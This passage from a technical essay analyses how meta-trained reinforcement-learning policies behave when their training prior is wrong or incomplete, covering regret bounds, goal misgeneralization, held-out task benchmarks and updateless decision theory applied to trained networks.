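### A prior that is slightly wrong everywhere

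The regret bound covers one task at a time. A designer may also want to know how much return is lost overall by training on a prior q when the tasks come from p. Let ε be the total variation distance between p and q, which is half the sum of |p(θ) − q(θ)| over all tasks θ. Let each reward lie in a range of width B, so that returns over H steps lie in a range of width HB.

Changing p into q takes probability ε away from some tasks and gives it to others. For a fixed policy, this can change the expected return by at most εHB. Write J_p and J_q for expected return under the two priors, and π_p and π_q for the policies that are Bayes-optimal for them. Then

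J_p(π_p) − J_p(π_q) = [J_p(π_p) − J_q(π_p)] + [J_q(π_p) − J_q(π_q)] + [J_q(π_q) − J_p(π_q)].

Each outer bracket is at most εHB. The middle one is zero or negative, because π_q is the best policy under q. The loss from the wrong prior is therefore at most 2εHB, or 2εHB + δ if the trained network falls short of the optimum under q by δ.

For the two arms, training at w = 0.3 and deploying at w = 0.5 gives ε = 0.2. The policy plays safe and earns 1 when it could have earned 1.09, a loss of 0.09 against a bound of 0.8. The optimal policy changes abruptly at w = 0.4, but the loss changes smoothly because the old and new policies earn almost the same near that threshold.

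Thompson sampling, which at each step draws one task from the posterior and takes the best action for that task, is more sensitive. Simchowitz and colleagues compare two runs of it, one with the right prior and one with the wrong one, and prove that their expected rewards differ by at most 2εH²B. With H = 10, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, this allows a loss of 2, against 0.2 for the Bayes-optimal policy. Their proof has three steps:

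1. At any step, the posteriors from the two priors differ by at most 2ε on average, whichever algorithm collected the evidence.
2. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the posterior, so its action probabilities differ by no more than the posteriors do. Over H steps, the distributions of whole episodes differ by at most 2εH.
3. Two episodes can differ in reward by at most HB.

The extra factor of H reflects losses that can actually occur. Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the horizon is long, the arms far outnumber the steps and ε is very small, there are priors for which the loss is about εH²/2. A bandit with a thousand ordinary arms and one coded arm illustrates how this arises. In 99% of tasks, one ordinary arm gives a reward of 1, the other ordinary arms give 0, and the coded arm gives a tiny reward that identifies the winner. In the remaining 1%, which the wrong prior omits,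 the coded arm gives 1 and all the others give 0.

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior never pulls the coded arm, because that arm is never the best one in any task the prior allows. It tries ordinary arms one by one and will almost certainly not find the winner in ten pulls. With the right prior, it has a 1% chance at each step of drawing a task in which the coded arm is best. When that happens, it pulls the coded arm, learns the winner by accident, and collects 1 on every remaining pull. Over ten steps, this adds about 0.44 to the expected reward, more than double the 0.2 that a Bayes-optimal policy can lose. The Bayes-optimal policy would pull the coded arm first under either prior, for its information, and earn about 9.

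Simchowitz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 20 arms, 16 tasks and ten pulls, in which four of the arms identify the task but never pay the most. Thompson sampling never pulled those arms, even with the correct prior. A method that looks one step ahead pulled them first and, given the correct prior, did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. Four of the tasks make up 90% of the true prior, while the misspecified prior is uniform, so ε is 0.65. The Bayes-optimal bound is then 13B, more than the 10B at stake in the whole episode. The bound is uninformative whenever ε is at least one half.

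The bound on how much a wrong prior can reduce performance depends on the training loss. It is smaller for a network trained on return than for one that learns to do Thompson sampling by imitating an expert.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the training environments from the test environments. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ, the bound on how far returns can fall from training to test includes √(2D)/(1 − γ), plus terms for the finite number of training tasks. Unlike total variation, D can be bounded by separate contributions from starting states, transitions and rewards, so one can see which kind of change matters most. But the KL bound can be much looser. If training leaves out tasks that make up 1% of deployment and keeps the rest in proportion,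 D is about 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the KL term is then 1.4, while the total variation bound on the fall for a fixed policy is 0.1.

D is infinite when training includes tasks that never occur at test time. Liu treats this case separately and finds that adding training tasks only weakly related to the target can weaken the guarantee. A possible reason, based on the bound for rare tasks, is that every unrelated task lowers P(θ) for the tasks that matter.

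All of these guarantees concern averages over tasks. If a task missing from training makes up 1% of deployment, a policy can fail completely on it and still satisfy the 2εHB bound.

### Certainty about the wrong task

When the predictor trained on equal numbers of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is tested on a coin with a bias of 0.6, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 12 heads and 8 tails, the odds are 4⁴ = 256 to 1. As the tosses continue, the probability the predictor assigns to a bias of 0.8 approaches 1, so its forecast for heads approaches 0.8, although the real frequency is 0.6.

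The divergence of each listed coin from the real one determines which of them wins:

- For 0.8 it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 nats per toss.
- For 0.2 it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.382 nats per toss.

The log odds grow by the difference, 0.277 per toss on average. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the tasks in the support with the smallest divergence from the true one. Raventós and colleagues' list-based estimator does the same when it grows more confident in a slope of 1 even though the true slope is different.

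For a coin from the training distribution, the predictor's total excess loss never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the sequence. For the coin with bias 0.6, which the training distribution left out, the excess loss grows by 0.105 nats with every toss and reaches about 11 nats after 100 tosses.

A fair coin is equally far from both listed coins, so the log odds between them wander with no overall direction. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least four, in which case the predictor favors one of the two biases by at least 256 to 1. Later it may become equally confident in the other. A high posterior probability is therefore not evidence that the policy trained on the task.

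Depending on the payoffs, a false belief can harm an acting policy when the nearest training task calls for a different action from the real one. Suppose a policy trains over long episodes in which a risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and at deployment the probability is 0.6. If the safe arm gives 0.5, becoming certain that the probability is 0.8 does no harm, because the risky arm is still better. If the safe arm gives 0.7, a policy with the same certainty loses an expected 0.1 on every pull for the rest of the episode. Only an early run of failures could prevent this, by sending the policy back to the safe arm.

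This account assumes that the network was trained on histories like those the new task produces. This holds over 20 tosses, where a new coin with a bias of 0.6 gives about 12 heads, and a training coin with a bias of 0.8 gives exactly 12 heads in about 2% of sequences. Over 1,000 tosses, the new coin gives about 600 heads, but the probability of exactly 600 heads from the training coin is about 10⁻⁴⁷, so no training run contains such a sequence. The ideal predictor would still forecast 0.8, but the network's prediction for such a sequence was never tested in training. As the episode gets longer, a task left out of training can therefore produce histories that are practically impossible under the training distribution. This happens sooner when the task diverges more from the nearest training task.

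### Histories the objective ignores

If every training coin is two-headed or two-tailed, a head followed by a tail has probability zero under both kinds of coin. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so it gives no prediction for the next flip. The sequence also doesn't affect the training loss, so the network can minimize that loss whether it predicts heads, tails, or even odds after seeing it.

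The theory leaves the answer open. When a history has zero probability under the prior, Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be any distribution, and suggest falling back on the prior as one option. In a trained network, the answer depends on how the network generalises, which in turn depends on its architecture, starting weights and optimiser. The result can be good, as with regression transformers that learned a prior covering more than their listed tasks. It can also be hard to interpret, like the posterior that Aswadi and colleagues recovered for a prompt outside a list of eight tasks.

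The best-known case of an agent generalising badly comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels, where it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere at test time, the agent often ran past it to the end, still clearing the obstacles on the way.

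Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward on every training level, so the loss could not favour one goal over the other. Training included no levels with the coin in the middle, so the agent's behaviour there depended on how the network generalised. Moving the coin in a small share of training levels made the agent fail to collect it much less often. This change gives the new histories a positive probability, so the objective then depends on what the agent does after them. The experiment shows how such a failure can arise in one game, but not how common it is in larger systems.

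### Held-out goals and rewards

Papers on meta-reinforcement learning often report results on "unseen" tasks, a word that covers several of these situations. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the designer holds out some tasks from the training pool for testing, but all the tasks come from the same distribution. In its example, a network that has learned to tell various pairs of animals apart is tested on a new pair, such as cats and horses. Success on such a test shows that the network can fill in the gaps between its training tasks, but it is little evidence of how the network will do on tasks from a region that training never sampled.

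Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on goals from a region left out of training. In their Wind environment, an agent has to reach a goal in an unknown place while correcting for wind from an unknown direction. Training covered every wind direction but no goals in the upper-left quadrant, and gave the agent three attempts per task. They compared their method, MetaBFM, to a standard policy with memory, trained on return. The two did about equally well on new goals in the other three quadrants, but MetaBFM did significantly better on goals in the missing quadrant.

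The standard policy's prior gives the missing quadrant probability zero. If rewards come only near the goal, then under this prior it is impossible to search the other three quadrants thoroughly and find nothing, just as it is impossible to search a maze thoroughly and find no route when all the mazes have been filtered to have one.

MetaBFM avoids some of this problem by training on rewards that no designer wrote. It learns a vector of features φ(s) for each state s and trains a policy to maximise φ(s)·z for many vectors z. On a new task, it estimates z by least squares from the rewards received so far and follows the policy for that z. Earlier methods of this kind needed a large set of labelled data before they could start. In 2025, Rupf and others showed how to estimate z during the task. Training on many vectors z in effect widens the training distribution from a few reward functions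 to a whole family, although the estimate of z is not a Bayesian posterior.

A second experiment gives the standard policy an even narrower prior. Agents trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker's body and physics, always with the same reward for walking. At test time, Grigsby and colleagues replaced this reward with others, including rewards for walking backward, crouching, and crouching while walking. The standard policy did not follow the new rewards. Even an ideal policy for this training distribution would have no reason to, because only one reward function ever occurred in training, so the policy's prior assigns it probability 1. With its least-squares estimate, MetaBFM kept improving at the new objectives long after the two attempts it had trained on.

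The wider family of rewards has drawbacks. On the ordinary walking reward, MetaBFM with the estimated z was noticeably weaker than the standard policy. In the Wind environment, it needed more than 20 attempts to finish adapting, though training had allowed only three. MetaBFM can also run in a mode that imitates the standard policy, but a person has to pick the mode because nothing in the system determines whether the current task lies outside the training distribution.

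Changes in physics give a more measurable comparison. Grigsby and colleagues had a simulated humanoid robot follow recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The table gives the average error in joint positions.

| Training | Error under familiar physics | Error under new physics |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
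| Varied wind and gravity, with the physics estimated from the history | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varied training raised the error under familiar physics by 13% and lowered it under new physics by 22%. Estimating the physics from the history removed most of that increase and also lowered the error slightly under new physics. The best of the three policies still had a 20% higher error under new physics than under familiar physics.

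### Held-out families of tasks

The hardest standard test on held-out tasks is Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm trains on 10 or 45 families of tasks, such as pushing an object or opening a drawer, and is tested on five others. MetaBFM matched the standard policy on the 45 training families but failed on the five held-out ones in every mode. When Grigsby and colleagues gave the robot a new reward for reaching a hidden target, which requires only familiar movements, the mode with an estimated z improved steadily, while the other modes stayed near chance. A broad family of rewards therefore seems to help only when the new task needs movements the policy already has.

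Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *METTA*. Their agent's memory is a small network that takes a gradient step on each new observation, so it keeps learning during deployment. The agent also stores a summary of each finished episode. On the held-out families, it succeeded in more than half of its attempts, whether it was trained on 10 families or 45. It beat the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points and did substantially better than RL².

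Najar and colleagues attribute the result to the memory that keeps learning, but one of their tests weakens this explanation. Switching off the gradient steps hardly changed success with 10 training families, but it caused a large drop in a maze where only the goal gives a reward. This is probably because the agent observes the goal's position in the tests with several families and mainly has to recognise the kind of task, while in the maze it has to find the goal.

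The agent's internal summaries for held-out tasks were also close to those for related training tasks. This suggests the agent may treat a new task as the most similar training task, as the predictor did with the coin of bias 0.6, and succeed when the same movements work for both. An average over five families could also combine near-perfect success on some with failure on others.

The two studies' results on the 45-family test are hard to reconcile. Grigsby and colleagues used a faster version of the benchmark and began training from recorded demonstrations, and either difference could explain part of the gap. Both studies present most of their Meta-World results as curves, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

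Poor performance on a held-out task need not come from the prior. In Najar and colleagues' maze, the transformer agent TrMRL visited about a third of the maze, and its routes in consecutive episodes overlapped completely. Their own agent visited 45%, with an overlap of 0.79. If the goal could be anywhere, repeating a failed route makes no sense under any reasonable prior, so TrMRL's repetition looks like a failure to reach the optimum in training.

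### Training that hedges

A designer who suspects that the prior is too narrow can widen it with little extra loss on the original tasks. In the earlier example of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose that 1% of training coins instead have a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The new ideal predictor assigns every sequence at least 0.99 times the probability that the old one did. Its extra log loss on the two original coins is therefore at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, over a whole sequence of any length.

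The gain appears slowly. For the coin with a bias of 0.6, after 12 heads in 20 tosses the predictor assigns only a 4% probability to the coin being from the uniform group. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, that probability is 99%, and the forecast is 0.60. For an acting policy, the new prior is ε = 0.01 away from the old one, so the policy loses at most 2% of HB on the original tasks. However, the network has to learn the uniform group from 1% of its episodes, and a designer can include only tasks that someone can describe.

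Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, tried to train agents to respond to unfamiliarity itself. They start from a distinction in economics between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability to every outcome, so it treats the two alike. Suppose it must choose between a sure payment of 0 and a draw from a box of marbles with unknown payoffs. If its prior makes payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, it is indifferent. An agent averse to ambiguity takes the sure payment. One way to model such an agent is to give it a set of priors and have it value each action by its lowest expected reward under any of them.

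Their method produces a similar attitude through training. In their main experiment, the agent chooses between two urns of ten marbles each and receives the payoff of one marble drawn from the chosen urn.

1. Train several agents separately, from different starting weights, on urns with white, red and green marbles worth 0, −1 and +1. Each agent comes close to the same Bayes-optimal policy, so the agents agree on these urns.
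2. Freeze the agents. On marbles they have never seen, they tend to disagree, because training did not constrain their answers.
3. Train one more agent, the top-policy, on urns that may also contain blue marbles. It does not see the marbles. For each action, it receives only the average and the spread of the frozen agents' value estimates.
4. Test the whole system on urns with yellow marbles, which none of the agents has ever met.

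The spread of the value estimates grew with the number of yellow marbles. The system tended to avoid urns containing yellow marbles in favour of an urn of white ones when blue marbles had been worth −1 in training, and to choose the urns with yellow marbles when blue had been worth +1. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five systems for each condition and tested them on all 66 possible mixtures of marbles, with 100 orderings of each. They also report that in a grid world where the agent collects marbles, the payoff of the blue marbles again determined the agent's attitude toward a new colour.

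The method works by turning a history that training could not produce into one that it could. A yellow marble is new to the frozen agents, but the top-policy's only input is their disagreement, which also occurred in training. The top-policy's caution is therefore a learned prior too. Training with harmful blue marbles teaches it to expect harm wherever the frozen agents disagree. If most new things in deployment are harmless or useful, the system will miss out on reward by avoiding them.

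The method requires training several complete agents and then a top-policy, which must be trained on tasks that are unfamiliar to the frozen agents. Letting the top-policy see the marbles directly would allow it to respond differently in different situations, but Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that it could then learn that blue is bad and ignore the disagreement signal, which would make it useless when yellow marbles appear. They leave this problem for future work.

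Disagreement also reveals only histories that the frozen agents have not practised. Suppose several networks are trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, then shown 12 heads and 8 tails from a coin with a bias of 0.6. Such sequences are common in training, so every network that learned its task well will forecast a probability of heads close to 0.8. Because the networks agree, a top-policy trained to be careful when they disagree will treat the coin as familiar. Networks can also agree on histories that are new to all of them if they generalise in the same way. If every agent trained on CoinRun runs to the end of the level, comparing them will not show that the coin is somewhere else.

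## Is a policy fixed by its training prior updateless?

A meta-trained policy keeps the same prior after training ends, even on tasks that its training left out. Some decision theorists think an ideal agent would do something similar on purpose. Such an agent, which they call updateless, picks the policy with the highest expected value under a fixed prior, then follows it whatever it later observes.

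### Policies chosen before the evidence

The idea was developed on the web forum LessWrong. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks what a program should output if it can read its own source code and has received a string X that holds all its memories and observations. In his answer, the program works out how every possible world it cares about would go for each output it could give on X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility over all of them. The weights on the worlds never change. The program doesn't need to set any world's probability to zero and rescale the rest, because a world where nothing depends on its answer to X adds the same amount to the value of every answer and so doesn't affect the choice.

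The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, distinguishes three versions. UDT 1.0 chooses an action for the input it has received. UDT 1.1 chooses a policy, a complete rule from inputs to actions, and then takes the action the policy gives for its input. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent sees a red or a blue light, and a perfect predictor pays it only if it would press different buttons for the two colours. An agent that chooses separately for each colour has no reason to prefer either button, so it earns nothing if it breaks ties the same way each time. An agent that chooses a whole policy picks one button for red and the other for blue. UDT 2 also chooses a whole policy, but it writes the policy as a program and decides how long to think before choosing.

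McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes UDT 1.1 as a formula. For every rule f, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible courses E that events could take, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The calculation does not depend on any input. On receiving X, the agent returns f*(X), where f* is the rule with the highest EU.

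The meta-training objective, the sum over tasks and histories of P(θ) P(h | θ, π) R(h), has the same form. A task together with its complete history corresponds to E, and the return corresponds to U. Training compares whole policies under one fixed distribution. If it finds the optimum, the trained network outputs the best policy's action for any history it receives. Under this correspondence, an exactly optimal meta-trained policy is updateless.

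### Ordinary tasks

For most tasks, calling a policy updateless adds nothing, because an agent that updates would act the same way. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program assigns a probability to red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The rule with the best average score gives the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. These are the Bayesian forecasts, though the program only compared rules by their average scores, as log-loss training does.

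The same holds for the safe arm and the risky arm. With good tasks in 60% of episodes, the best policy tries the risky arm and switches to the safe arm after a failure. An agent that updates after the failure gives the good task a probability of 0.27 and values another risky pull at 0.36, so it also switches to the safe arm, which is worth 0.5. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories*, choosing by updated beliefs and choosing a policy in advance lead to "identical policies" in normal problems.

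The agreement depends on the assumption, used to derive Bayes-optimality, that the environment's part of P(h | θ, π) does not contain π. Under this assumption, the policy's choice after one history does not affect episodes that never reach that history. The assumption can fail if something in the environment predicts the policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes such a case. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

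To turn this into a training task, let the coin land heads in a fraction q of episodes. After heads, the simulator runs a copy of the current policy on the tails history and gives a reward of 10,000 if the copy pays. If the policy pays with probability p after tails, its expected return is

J = q × 10,000p − (1 − q) × 100p = p × [10,000q − 100(1 − q)].

Refusing earns 0 at any q, so the best policy always pays when the bracket is positive, which happens when q exceeds 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Below that value, the best policy always refuses.

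| Share of heads episodes (q) | Average return of a policy that pays | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,950 | Pay |
| 0.05 | 405 | Pay |
| 0.01 | 1 | Pay |
| 0.005 | −49.5 | Refuse |

An agent that has seen tails is certain of tails, whatever q was. Under this posterior, paying is worth −100 in every row of the table, so the backward calculation that solves ordinary tasks would have it refuse in all of them. The updateless policy and the updating one differ here. If the network also had an output trained to report the probability of heads, it would correctly report zero and still pay, so its action would not match its reported probability even with equal loss weights.

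The relevant q comes from the effective prior, which depends on how the training loss weights episodes. If heads comes up in 0.5% of episodes but the loss counts each of those three times, q is about 1.5% and the best policy pays.

The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability c, paying is better when 10,000q(2c − 1) exceeds 100(1 − q). For a fair coin, c only has to exceed 0.505. Dai writes the problem as a short program and makes the decision depend on how accurate the agent thinks Omega's prediction is.

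### Why training may not find the paying policy

A training algorithm can fail to find a policy that is optimal for its objective. A standard policy-gradient method makes each action the agent took in an episode more or less likely, in proportion to the return. In a heads episode the agent takes no action, so the reward of 10,000 reinforces nothing. In a tails episode, paying brings a return of −100. The method's average estimate of dJ/dp is therefore −100(1 − q), while the true value is 10,000q − 100(1 − q). For a fair coin the estimate is −50 and the true value is 4,950, so training pushes p toward zero although raising it would increase the average return. The usual proof that the estimate is correct on average assumes that the environment's responses do not depend on the policy's weights, but in heads episodes they do. A designer could fix this by treating the copy's answer as one of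 the agent's own actions in heads episodes, or by comparing the total returns of many slightly altered networks over batches that include both outcomes.

That calculation is an inference from the form of the estimator, but there is a published theorem for a different family of algorithms, value-based reinforcement learning, which estimates the return from each action and favours the highest. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) show that when the environment responds to the agent's policy, such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. Paying after tails fails this condition, because refusing saves 100 once the policy is held fixed. If their theorem applies to this version of the mugging, value-based training cannot settle on paying either.

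Repetition alone does not help. According to LessWrong's wiki page *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky argues that an agent who faces the problem repeatedly should pay to improve its chances in the next round, and causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an act causes, seems to give the same answer. Meta-training repeats the problem many times, but the objective credits an action only with rewards from its own episode, so a payment gets no credit for a reward it leads to in the next episode.

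Whether a trained policy pays thus depends on the training algorithm as well as the objective. A network trained by standard methods would probably refuse to pay, behaving in this problem like an agent that updates.

### The case for an early commitment

Paying is best under the prior from before the toss but refusing is best under the posterior, so an updateless agent needs to know which moment's beliefs to treat as its prior. Nesov points out that an agent who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. Omega gives no advance notice, so the agent can only behave as if it had signed. A reply under his post argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays in a certain situation has to pay when it arises.

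*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates a second, strategic argument with Chicken, a game in which each of two players either dares or swerves. One player, the predictor, foresees how Alice will respond and moves first. Alice loses 10 if both dare, 1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares while the predictor swerves. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor dare, it dares and she loses 1, but if she would dare whatever she saw, it swerves and she loses nothing. An agent that reconsiders after seeing the predictor dare will swerve, because it would rather lose 1 than 10, so the predictor can exploit it.

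Macé, Clifton and Kollin do not discuss what this implies for training. Once a policy always dares, it never sees this predictor dare, so the history in which the predictor dares has probability zero. The policy's response to that history still determines its return, because the predictor acts on what the response would be. The training objective therefore depends on behavior after a history of probability zero, which it does not in ordinary tasks.

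The strategic argument also has a weakness when several agents follow it. Demski describes an updateless agent as one that wants to move first in every game, because deciding early is always at least as good if one option is to decide later. Two such agents each try to commit first, before thinking much about what the other will do. He calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If both commit to daring, both lose 10.

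### Priors that are ignorant or arbitrary

Alice may also commit before she has thought of every kind of opponent. Suppose that, with probability c, she faces a crazy predictor that dares whatever she does. She loses 10c on average if she always dares and 1 if she swerves whenever the predictor dares, so she should swerve if c is above 0.1. If she never thought of crazy predictors, her prior leaves them out, and she commits to daring.

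Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it keeps its plan after it becomes aware of a new possibility. Such an agent behaves consistently over time, but it crashes into every crazy predictor. Its plan may also stop making sense, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the planned action. They propose that an agent should be open-minded instead. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset over all the possibilities it now knows, then follows whichever policy still open to it does best under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have considered crazy and normal predictors equally likely, always daring would lose her 5 on average, so she swerves.

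The proposal can make Alice exploitable. A normal predictor that knows she is open-minded can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also define a version that goes back to the old plan whenever a revision would make the agent exploitable in this way, and they prove that no rule can both always avoid exploitation and always be best under the revised prior. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable, because an agent that endorses its new prior has to accept the policy that is best under it.

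One objection is that Alice could have reserved some probability for possibilities she had not thought of. The reply is that she should, but she still has to decide what to do once she learns of a specific one. A harder question is how to set the revised prior. One proposal keeps the ratios between the old probabilities and leaves the new possibility's share open. Critics object that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues take the rule for setting priors as an input to their theory and are not sure that any principled rule exists.

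### How early is early enough?

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise in which the agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy using the beliefs it has by then, and lets that policy determine how to use whatever it works out later. In one test case, Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi. If the agent chooses its policy before it can compute the digit, it commits to paying. Choosing earlier makes it pay for digits that are easier to compute too, but it has to rely on cruder beliefs and accept "crazier possibilities". Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it has no principle for deciding how early to choose.

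The difficulty extends beyond this method. An agent that learns a fact can act better wherever the fact matters, but if it acts on the fact, it loses the benefits of cooperating with the agent it would have been had the fact been different. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid the problem, because that decision would itself depend on the facts. On this view, each fact involves its own trade-off between learning and commitment, and no general rule settles them all.

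*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an updateless agent can fail to learn at all. Suppose Omega returns every week and always refers to the original toss. An updateless agent pays every time, because its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 because it would have received a million dollars if the coin had landed heads, which it knows did not happen. Some readers will find this harder to accept each week, and harder still if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

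His second example is Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth. If the agent's prior gives Lizard World enough weight, the agent refuses Omega on Earth and never collects the lizards' reward. With Nesov's payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance of Lizard World is enough if the reward is $5 million. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior contains many such worlds.

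Demski considers a possible remedy he calls Eventual Learning. The agent acts as an updateless agent would with a prior updated on its observations from before a cutoff, and the cutoff moves forward over time without limit. The agent would eventually stop paying for the old coin, but if the cutoff moved slowly enough, it could still pay when Omega tossed a new one. Demski offers the rule mainly to show the conflict between learning and updatelessness, and does not insist that every rational agent follow it.

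The post includes a dialogue with a critic, who makes two main objections. The first is that an updateless agent passes up the act that is best in its present situation only when it has a good reason, and that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. He imagines designers who want to give an AI the human prior but can't tell which of two candidates it is. They would want the AI to learn which one is right, and he thinks people are in the same position regarding the prior they should endorse.

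The critic also objects that an agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself into one that does not. Demski replies that he knows of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own decision procedure either. Seven months later, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

### A prior supplied by a training pipeline

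These arguments concern an agent's own earlier beliefs. Nesov's argument for paying relies on the fact that the agent itself, before the toss, would have wanted to be an agent that pays. A meta-trained policy's prior comes from sampling frequencies and loss weights, and the policy may never have held it as a belief. If it never did, only the designer's earlier wishes could justify the payment.

Dai considers the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which fits this situation. The program works out what its creator would have written down as the best output for every possible input, given unlimited time, and returns the entry for the input it has received. A program that follows this rule pays Omega, because paying had the highest expected utility for the creator when the program was written.

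Meta-training can be seen as an approximate way of filling in such a table, but it uses the effective prior, whereas the creator would use the intended distribution. Suppose a designer expects heads in 0.5% of deployment episodes but raises its share to 5% in training to give the network more practice. The best policy in training pays, and in deployment it loses 49.5 per episode on average. A tails episode looks the same at either frequency, so the policy cannot detect the error.

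One way to defuse the dispute is to say that updateless theories are about which policy to choose and updateful theories are about which act to choose. For a meta-trained network, the training program makes the first choice and the network makes the second. *Coherent Care*, a LessWrong post, rejects this reconciliation, arguing that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose. This objection applies to the network to some extent, because the same weights produce its responses to heads and to tails.

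The training pipeline also determines how early the agent commits. A policy can be updateless only about things that vary between training episodes, since the effective prior gives probability 1 to anything that stays the same. If every episode uses the same digit of pi, and that digit means the agent is asked to pay, heads never occurs and the best policy refuses. If every episode uses a different digit and half of them count as heads, the best policy pays, even if the network can compute the digit in front of it. The designer's choice of what to redraw in each episode plays the same role as Demski's choice of how long to think before choosing a policy.

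Strange tasks can influence behaviour in the same way as Lizard World. A comment under Nesov's post introduces No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If No-mega appears in a fraction r of episodes and Omega with its fair coin in the rest, a policy that pays Omega earns 4,950(1 − r) on average, and one that refuses earns 10,000r. Paying is better only if r is below about 0.33. People can disagree about how likely No-mega is in the philosophical version. The designer sets r in training, but the right value for deployment may be just as hard to know.

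### Further training as updating

The posts on open-minded updatelessness are about agents that revise their own priors, so applying their terms to retraining is an inference. With frozen weights, new observations change what the policy does but not its prior. Further training on the same distribution also leaves the effective prior unchanged, but the learned prior can still change. This happened in the regression networks that approached ridge regression and later specialised in their task lists.

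Training on episodes selected by their outcome is a full Bayesian update, applied to the training distribution. If designers continue training only on episodes in which the coin landed tails, q becomes zero and the best policy refuses to pay. The retrained policy then gives up an average of 4,950 on every future fair toss. Designers could do this by accident if they collected deployment records and kept only those in which the agent had to make a choice. The agent makes no choice in heads episodes, so the filter would remove all of them.

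Adding tasks that training had left out is a different kind of change, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If a designer adds crazy predictors to the training of a Chicken-playing policy at a frequency of 0.2, always daring would have an average payoff of -2 and swerving a payoff of -1, so the best policy switches to swerving. Whether this counts as open-minded revision or as updating depends on where the 0.2 comes from. The change fits Macé and colleagues' definition if 0.2 is the frequency the designer now thinks training should have used from the start. If the designer chose it to match the opponents the policy met in deployment, the new prior also contains evidence from after the commitment.

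Some systems keep changing their weights during use. Najar and colleagues' agent, for example, updates its memory with a gradient step on each new observation. If meta-training included these updates and scored their results, they are part of the trained policy, just like changes in a recurrent network's activations, and the prior over tasks stays fixed even though the weights change. If the updates were added after meta-training, they were not part of what was optimized, so the combined system is not guaranteed to be optimal for the training prior or any other.
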